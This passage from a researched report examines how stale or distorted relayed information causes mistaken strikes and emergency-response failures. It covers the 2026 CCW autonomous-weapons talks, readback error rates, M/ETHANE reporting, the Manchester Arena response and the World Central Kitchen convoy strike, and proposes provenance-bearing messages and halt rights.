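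These requirements concern the weapon more than the intelligence behind the target. A missile could pass every test and still hit a school because someone supplied the wrong coordinates. The stricter American rules on old information are in Joint Publication 3-60, the military's targeting doctrine. According to Just Security, the doctrine requires current target data and expects officers to review intelligence from all sources before accepting a database label. Yet the April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine still treats MIDB, the outdated database, as authoritative.

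In 2026, the White House ordered a review of the directive. That review could close part of this gap by requiring developers to show operators how old the information behind a target is. The Lieber Institute suggests other safeguards, including minimum review procedures and more explainable systems.

### What the draft treaty elements require

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on elements for a possible agreement. The draft in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that states should take. They bear on information in different ways:

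| Element | What states should ensure | What this means for information |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | A human assesses the legal obligations | Someone has to judge, but the text does not set out which facts that person needs |
| Anticipated effects | Those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects | They need to know who and what is in the area |
| Limits | Restrictions on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | A time limit also restricts how old the commander's information can become |
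| Deactivation | People can switch the weapon off in time, or it disables or destroys itself | Switching it off helps only if someone learns of the mistake |
| Interfaces | People can understand the displays | A clear display can still show an old record |
| Automation bias | Measures reduce it as far as possible | Operators should have some reason and opportunity to question the software |

Time limits are useful because they can be added to the age of a report. If a commander's latest information about a road is ten minutes old at launch and the weapon may attack for 30 minutes, its last attack could be based on information 40 minutes old. The draft does not require him to add the two figures or to know either one exactly.

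The draft also prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. This prohibition comes closest to requiring accurate and current information, because nobody can anticipate the effects of an attack on a road without knowing who uses the road. But the draft did not explicitly require information to be accurate or to include its age or source.

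The deactivation measure is weaker than it may appear because it allows self-destruction as an alternative to human intervention. A drone that nobody can recall could meet it by destroying itself after an hour, which would limit the damage but not protect people it attacked by mistake before then.

### The text agreed in September

The experts' final report, adopted overnight after they ran out of time on Friday 4 September 2026, still calls for control and human judgment, along with measures to mitigate risk. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said when presenting the report in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that these measures rested on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of autonomous weapons in different circumstances.

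Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations. It attributes the weakening to states including Russia and the United States. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States had sought flexibility on human judgment.

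The traceability requirement removed from the draft applied to how the weapon worked. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes it as a requirement for the weapon's "operation and functioning". Keeping it could have helped investigators establish why a weapon chose a target, but would probably not have obliged anyone to record the provenance of the information used, such as the date of the photograph behind a target list.

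The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, also wanted to restore a rule that would have dealt more directly with old information. The rule would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC's example of a target that can change is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank doesn't switch to civilian use, so an old report of one is less likely to endanger civilians, provided the weapon finds the same tank. The rule would protect civilians less well when the target is a building, because a former barracks can become a school.

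The final report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one or more weapons and technological components, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the person operating the system. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. The looser wording could cover distant sensors or analysis software that only sometimes supply a weapon with data.

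Sari is unsure whether states intended this, since it might oblige them to legally review equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon. But a wider review could be useful. If a database helps an autonomous weapon choose targets, the review would give lawyers and engineers a reason to test how quickly its records go out of date.

The definition excludes most of the failures in earlier sections, including Minab and Uruzgan, because people chose those targets. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave such cases to the existing duty to verify.

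Approving a group of targets can also take a weapon outside the definition. According to In den Bosch, the attackers must have determined the group themselves, such as a particular formation. A category within which the weapon makes its own choice does not qualify. This closely resembles the American distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The requirement also makes the age of information legally important, because a group that has scattered since the commander approved the attack may no longer be the group he chose.

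### The two-year mandate

Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 members of the convention. Those 70 were a majority of the members, but the convention decides by consensus, so they could not impose a treaty on the rest. Member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next.

Countries at UN talks agreed on 21 November to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate". The United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

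Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately, and pointed out that in October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had supported a call for negotiations.

The new mandate gives governments another chance to include rules on information, such as a maximum age for the reports behind an attack. But under the consensus rule, any state that opposed traceability in September can block its return.

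## Procedures that keep relayed information usable, and how well they work

Armed forces and police can improve the information behind their decisions without a new treaty by using procedures they already have, such as repeating a message back to the sender or reporting an incident in a fixed order. Most of these procedures require few resources, but people skip them under pressure, and some mistakes get past all of them.

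### Readback

In a readback, the receiver repeats a message and the sender confirms or corrects it. For example, an air traffic controller tells a pilot to descend to 10,000 feet, the pilot repeats the instruction, and the controller listens for a wrong number. If the pilot only says "roger", the controller knows the pilot heard a message but can't check whether the pilot heard it correctly.

The best measurements come from air traffic control, which records its radio traffic. In the 1990s American researchers reviewed about 145 hours of recordings from control towers, approach control facilities and en route centres. Pilots made mistakes in at most about 1 percent of readbacks, but controllers failed to correct roughly 40 percent of those mistakes, leaving up to 4 uncorrected mistakes per 1,000 readbacks. In a later study of approach control, pilots got 6 percent of readbacks wrong and controllers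 missed 92 percent of the mistakes, leaving about 55 per 1,000 uncorrected. Different methods of counting may explain some of the gap. Mistakes became more common as messages got longer and more complex.

Wings, an aviation magazine, attributes many of the missed mistakes to habit. Even experienced controllers who have given the same instruction many times can hear the answer they expect instead of the one they get. People who expect a bomber could easily make the same error.

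In the earlier relay example, 20 of 1,000 people were hostile, and an observer and three relays each got 5 percent of reports wrong. The table shows what happens if the relays use readback while the observer's error rate stays at 5 percent. It assumes that a relay who mishears a report repeats what he misheard. Two of the rates come from air traffic control, so they can only be a rough guide.

| Share of relay errors that readback catches | Error rate per relay | People reported "hostile" | Chance that a "hostile" report is true |
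|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 185 | 9% |
| 8% (the later study) | 4.6% | 177 | 9% |
| 60% (the 1990s recordings) | 2% | 118 | 15% |
| 80% | 1% | 93 | 20% |
| All | 0% | 68 | 28% |

If readback cuts each relay's error rate to 1 percent, a "hostile" report is true about 20 percent of the time, more than twice as often as without it. Perfect relaying would raise that only to 28 percent, the same as hearing the observer directly. Readback corrects only transmission mistakes, so if the observer mistook a farmer's spade for a rifle, three careful relays will still report a rifle.

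### Fixed report formats

British emergency services use a format called M/ETHANE for the first report from an incident. The letters stand for a declared major incident, the exact location, the type of incident, hazards, access routes, the number of casualties, and the emergency services present or needed. They omit the M for smaller incidents. The fixed format makes omissions easy to notice, so if a report has no entry for hazards, the control room knows to ask about them.

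In the British disaster exercise that Waring and colleagues studied, the fire service probably sent its first message within two or three minutes. The message declared a major incident and asked for ten fire engines, but did not describe what had happened. "You haven't said why," a commander complained afterwards. The sender had passed on a conclusion without the evidence for it, as the Hillsborough control box did when it asked for a "fleet of ambulances".

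Even the first letter can cause confusion. On 13 June 2023 a man killed three people in Nottingham. A witness at the Nottingham Inquiry (2026) agreed that the chief inspector running the police control room had been unclear whether anyone had formally declared a major incident. The witness apparently saw little practical difference between a major incident and Operation Plato, the police response to a marauding terrorist attack. But other services may depend on the declaration, because it activates their own emergency plans.

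People also get careless with fixed wording. In an analysis of 2,500 parts of controllers' messages, reported by the Flight Safety Foundation (1997), 40 percent contained at least one communication error. Controllers often left out key words, for example about frequencies or airspeed. Pilots probably understood most of these messages anyway, since they got few readbacks wrong, but someone from another organisation might not have.

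### Manchester: training that did not hold

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The emergency services had common procedures for such an attack, the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Programme (JESIP), which the Home Office introduced in 2012. Under JESIP, police, fire and ambulance commanders are supposed to meet near the scene, exchange M/ETHANE reports and assess the risks together.

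Sir John Saunders, who chaired the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), concluded that JESIP had failed in the response to the bombing, and not for the first time, according to The Conversation's *What psychology tells us about the failure of the emergency services*. BBC News reported his finding that communication between the three emergency services was "non-existent". Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* reports that the services did not gather at a single meeting point and that their control rooms had no shared radio channel.

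The police duty officer declared Operation Plato but did not tell the other services. More than nine months later, the force's senior leaders still had not realised this, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. The force also had three different plans for Operation Plato, and officers disagreed about which to follow. The North West Ambulance Service has admitted that it did not share its situation reports or major incident declarations, and had failed to learn from earlier joint exercises.

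Saunders found that one victim, John Atkinson, could have survived if the response had been adequate. He could not rule out that eight-year-old Saffie-Rose Roussos might have survived with better treatment.

We can learn little from Manchester about how well the procedures work, because people did not follow them. It is better evidence that training alone does not make people use them. The duty officer had to remember to call the other services while he was overloaded with other tasks. A radio channel that is always open depends less on one person's memory, and the Greater Manchester Combined Authority says the services and their control rooms now have one.

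The Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service also describes an exercise in passing on M/ETHANE messages, which responders ran three times. It says that fire crews went to an agreed meeting point in a real Operation Plato incident since the bombing. This is encouraging, but it is one incident, reported by a service that had reason to show improvement.

### Liaison officers and shared rooms

A liaison officer works alongside another organisation and passes information between it and their own. Commanders can also share a room so that they need to send fewer messages. The disaster exercise, which the Home Office funded, provides some evidence on both practices.

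In the scenario, a train had derailed, hit a tall building and several vehicles, and caused a bus to crash into an adult learning centre. Operational commanders worked at the site, while nearly all the tactical and strategic commanders above them were in a command centre about five miles away. Waring and colleagues transcribed nine of their meetings and interviewed seven commanders. Eight observers rated how clearly the agencies communicated and how well they came to share an understanding of the incident.

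The fire service's strategic commander visited the site, so the strategic group began with better information than the tactical group below it, which relied on sparse radio messages. The two groups' first meetings overlapped by 21 minutes, which kept that information from reaching the tactical commanders. Strategic commanders knew of a possible gas leak, but nobody invited the gas company to the first tactical meeting. Tactical commanders then sent responders into areas where gas might explode. In one part of the site, casualties waited more than an hour to be rescued.

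During the afternoon, the tactical commanders of the main emergency services decided to stay together between meetings. The observers' score for communication in the tactical group rose from 44 percent between one and four o'clock to 100 percent between four and seven. Sharing a room may well have helped, but by then the commanders had also had more time to learn about the incident and each other's jobs. The improvement looks smaller in the transcripts. The last tactical meeting contained about as much badly expressed or irrelevant material as the second, though it was less than half as long.

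Explaining the reason for a request helped too. The fire service wanted to know how many people had been at the site so that its crews could tell when to stop searching. Once the police understood this, they said they could not supply a reliable enough figure. Fire commanders then planned to dismantle the wreckage over days or weeks instead of waiting for a number.

The fire service's tactical commander stayed at the site and had a liaison officer in the command centre. One commander there had expected only an adviser, and said it had helped a great deal to have a fire officer of equal rank in the group.

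Improvised contact has a more mixed record. *Unified Command Case Study*, a teaching example from the US disaster agency FEMA, describes an emergency in which police and firefighters swapped radios to hear each other's traffic and met every hour. This solved some problems, but miscommunication continued. A liaison post also adds another relay. The College of Policing's *Command support* (2013), official guidance for British police, warns that an additional control room near the scene can delay or distort information passing up and down the chain of command.

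### Advance notice: the World Central Kitchen convoy

Aid groups in a war try to protect their staff by telling the armed forces where the staff will be. The armed forces then have to pass this on to every unit that might attack there. World Central Kitchen, an American charity, gave such notice for a food convoy in Gaza on 1 April 2024, but Israeli drones killed seven of its team that night.

The Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024) gives a detailed account. Its author, Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, could not compel evidence, but he saw the full drone video, without sound. The charity's requests to the Israeli military listed its vehicles, route and staff, with photographs of them. A liaison unit called CLA translated the approved details and sent them to Israel's Southern Command.

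Southern Command's main order for the delivery dealt mostly with the jetty where the food came ashore. The convoy's movements were in an annex, which the command distributed separately some hours later. Those details never reached the brigade or the drone operator.

A locally hired guard on one of the trucks fired into the air, and brigade officers concluded that Hamas was hijacking the convoy. They told CLA they were worried about armed men. CLA could not reach the convoy, so it contacted the charity's headquarters in the United States, which eventually exchanged WhatsApp messages with a team member at the warehouse. The answer was that the guards had "fake guns". These exchanges appear to have continued after the drones hit the vehicles.

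The brigade was therefore in touch with a unit that knew the plan. But it had raised a concern about gunmen, and Binskin does not mention anyone asking who owned the white pick-ups travelling with the trucks. Officers who had read the annex would have known that the charity's staff were in those pick-ups.

The notice was also incomplete. According to JNS's *Israel rejects UN claim it deliberately targeted aid workers* (2026), the military said the charity had not told it about the armed guards. CLA told Binskin it would have refused permission for them. An officer who knew the plan would still have seen gunmen who were not in it and might have suspected a hijacking, but he would also have known that attacking the pick-ups could kill aid workers.

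The vehicles had the charity's logo on their roofs, but Israeli investigators said the drone operators could not see it at night. Binskin recommended markings visible in the dark, reliable real-time contact between aid groups and CLA, and sharing the vehicles' GPS positions with the military. Markings alone would not show who is in a vehicle, because anyone can copy them. Liebermann's *Armed group posing as aid workers targeted in Israeli strike, Israel says* reports the Israeli military's account of striking armed men who were using a vehicle with the charity's logo. An enemy would find it harder to fake a marking, an advance listing and a live position that all match.

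World Central Kitchen (2026) rejects the Israeli account, saying the military had a clear view of marked vehicles and knew the aid team's movements and identities in advance. CLA did know the movements and identities, but Binskin found that this information had not reached the people who ordered the strikes. Recordings of the conversations between the drone operators and commanders would be valuable evidence, but the military has refused to release them, which has angered one victim's family.

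Aid groups had been warning for months that the notification system was broken, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). Human Rights Watch found "fundamental flaws" in it after examining eight attacks. In another case, in January 2024, troops fired towards an ambulance on its way to rescue a child, Hind Rajab, and killed both medics. According to *IDF orders criminal probes into Hind Rajab and Rafah paramedic killings* (Ben Kimon and Crissy, 2026), military prosecutors have ordered a criminal investigation because of apparent failures in coordinating the ambulance's movement. None of these sources gives the number of notified journeys that passed safely, so they can't show how much protection notice usually provides.

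### Direct contact with the observer

A commander who can talk to the observer, or see the same video, avoids the errors that relays add. Colonel Nochi Mendel, the brigade chief of staff who ordered the strikes on the convoy, watched the vehicles through a drone's camera from a control centre in Israel, according to Truthout's *Israeli Commander Says He’s “Not Sorry” For Ordering WCK Strike* (2026).

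Mendel also said that the drone's operators, at another base, had confirmed that an armed man was in one of the vehicles. Abushamala (2026), in *Israeli commander shows no remorse for Gaza strikes*, adds that the supposed weapon was a bag. The head of the Israeli inquiry told Binskin that officers had relied only on the operators' video feed to identify the gunmen as Hamas. Mendel and the operators were therefore probably interpreting the same images, so their agreement was weak evidence.

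The College of Policing warns commanders against relying only on the images on their screens, which it calls commanding "through a keyhole". A conversation can be more useful than a second look at the video if the commander asks the right questions. If Mendel had asked the operators what else the object could be, they might have mentioned a bag. But they might have been as certain as he was, and then he would have needed a source outside the room, such as the list of vehicles at CLA.

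### A message that includes its source

A short message can include a report's provenance, which helps the decision-maker recognise a copy or an outdated report. This invented example is for the operator of an armed drone:

| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A man with a long object got into the front of a white pick-up at the north warehouse |
| Observer | Camera operator, Drone 2, on infrared video; no other source |
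| Time seen | 22:47 |
| Relays | Camera operator to brigade desk to you |
| Confidence | Sure about the man; rifle possible, about 40 percent |
| What would disprove it | The aid office lists this pick-up, or a closer view shows a tool or bag |
| Who can stop the attack | You, the brigade desk or the aid office, on channel 4, until impact |

The claim describes what the camera operator saw, a long object, and gives "gunman" only as a possible interpretation. The drone operator can tell from the words "no other source" that a second message about the same man may be a copy. The time given is when somebody saw the man, so an operator who reads the message at 23:09 can tell that the sighting is 22 minutes old. For a security robot, the observer would be the detection software, and the confidence entry would give the share of its past alerts that were correct.

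The line stating what would disprove the claim gives the operator something to check. In March 2025, Israeli soldiers waiting in ambush near Rafah heard that five vehicles were approaching at high speed. Ben Kimon and Crissy report the military's finding that the soldiers opened fire after the vehicles stopped nearby and people got out quickly. The vehicles were ambulances and a fire engine. Phone footage shows rescue vehicles driving slowly with their emergency lights flashing (Frankel and Magdy, 2026, *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab*). If the warning had said, for example, "not a threat if emergency lights are on", the soldiers would have known what to look for.

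No one has tested this format, and the evidence for its parts is limited. Waring and colleagues suggest that time-stamped messages could have kept the two groups of commanders informed while their meetings overlapped. They add that someone would need the job of managing the messages, since people can't easily do that during a discussion. Operators could also start filling in the lines out of habit. Someone would also have to calibrate the operators' confidence figures, as engineers do with a classifier's scores.

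### Orders that state a purpose and limits

Brigade officers first asked to attack the pick-ups while they were parked outside the warehouse. Higher command refused because the aid trucks were too close. The division commander then ordered that there be no more strikes around humanitarian convoys that night, and the brigade commander passed the order on to Mendel.

This limit reached the officer who most needed it, unlike MacLellan's limits on Bloody Sunday. But when the pick-ups drove away from the warehouse, the brigade's staff decided that the situation had changed and they could now attack. Israeli investigators called this an incorrect interpretation. As with "running battle" in Londonderry, the dispute was about what a few words meant, and a readback would not have revealed the disagreement.

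It might have helped if the commander had explained the purpose of the direction, for example by saying, "We may be looking at aid workers. Don't attack any vehicle that has been with this convoy, wherever it goes, until CLA tells you whose it is." That reason would have applied to the pick-ups on the coast road as much as at the warehouse, and somebody could have checked whether CLA had identified the vehicle. The longer order takes perhaps ten seconds to say. Binskin could not establish how the commander had given the direction or whether it counted as a formal order, so some officers may have treated it as advice.

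An officer determined to attack could have found a way around the longer order too. The strike was also in an area where any attack needed the division commander's approval, a limit that left less room for interpretation.

### The right to call a halt

The refusal at the warehouse shows that an attack can be stopped when someone outside the group planning it has to approve it. The military's procedures also required the brigade to identify each vehicle again before attacking it, but the brigade did not do so after the first missile. The drones hit the three pick-ups about two minutes apart, and after each of the first two strikes, survivors moved to the next vehicle. Binskin concluded that one person probably died in the first strike and six in the other two.

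A proper check after the first missile might therefore have saved up to six people, but it would have needed information that the brigade lacked. Two more minutes of the same video might not have changed anybody's mind, and officers seem to have learned of their mistake from social media about an hour later. A check that included a call to CLA about the pick-ups would have been more likely to reveal the mistake.

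The IDF's *Conclusion of the investigation of the General Staff Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism* (2024) described the strikes as a serious violation of commands and procedures. The military dismissed two officers from their posts and reprimanded three. In August 2026 it decided against a criminal investigation. Frankel and Magdy report that the military said then that the convoy had left its agreed route. Binskin had found that this played no part in the decision to attack. The British, Australian and Canadian governments called the decision against a criminal investigation "shameful" in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint statement* (2026).

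Some organisations let anyone in the chain stop an attack, whatever their rank. Suppose five people can do so, and each has a 20 percent chance of recognising a wrong target and saying so. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one stops the attack is 67 percent. If all five are watching the same misleading video, that chance could be little better than 20 percent. People with different information, such as a liaison officer with a list of aid vehicles, are therefore more useful than extra people watching the same video.

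People will also stop some attacks that should go ahead. If each of the five people wrongly objects to 2 percent of valid attacks, together they will interrupt about 10 percent of them. This does little harm if a halt means a ten-minute pause before striking a building, but people could die if the target is a missile launcher about to fire. An enemy who gets onto the radio channel could also call false halts, so the channel needs protection.

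Someone with the right to halt an attack may not use it. The officer aboard the AWACS over Iraq in 1994 had full authority to stop the fighters, but did not expect them to fire so soon. A rule that pilots must wait for his answer before firing would have protected the helicopters better than his right to interrupt.

### What the procedures cost

The example message has about 80 words and takes around half a minute to say. Sixty such messages an hour would fill half of a radio channel's time. Reading each one back in full would fill the other half, leaving no time for anyone to call a halt on that channel. Longer messages also lead to more readback errors, so adding details by voice could make the report less accurate.

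Operators could instead split each message. They could say the claim, the time seen and the confidence aloud, in perhaps ten seconds, and have the receiver repeat only these. They could send the rest by text for the receiver to look up. Sixty short spoken messages an hour, with readbacks, would then take 20 minutes. Splitting messages works only if the receiver has time to look at the text. The College of Policing warns that too much information can severely limit a commander's ability to decide.

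Warnings also lose their value when people see too many of them. If cautious staff write "possible" on every report, the word doesn't help a commander tell reliable reports from doubtful ones, and a sensible commander will ignore it. Staff therefore need permission to say when they are sure, and somebody has to check how sure they said they were against what they later found.

Commanders can also override a clear warning, as they reportedly did with the alerts about old records before the strike on Minab. One answer is to require the officer who overrides a warning to write down why, and to keep both the warning and the reason attached to the target so that later reviewers see them. A hurried officer could still write "approved" every time without giving a real reason.

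Another option is to remove the power to override when waiting would do little harm. An officer who plans to bomb a building could be required to wait until someone has looked at a new photograph of it, while an officer facing an incoming missile may have under a minute and needs to be free to act.
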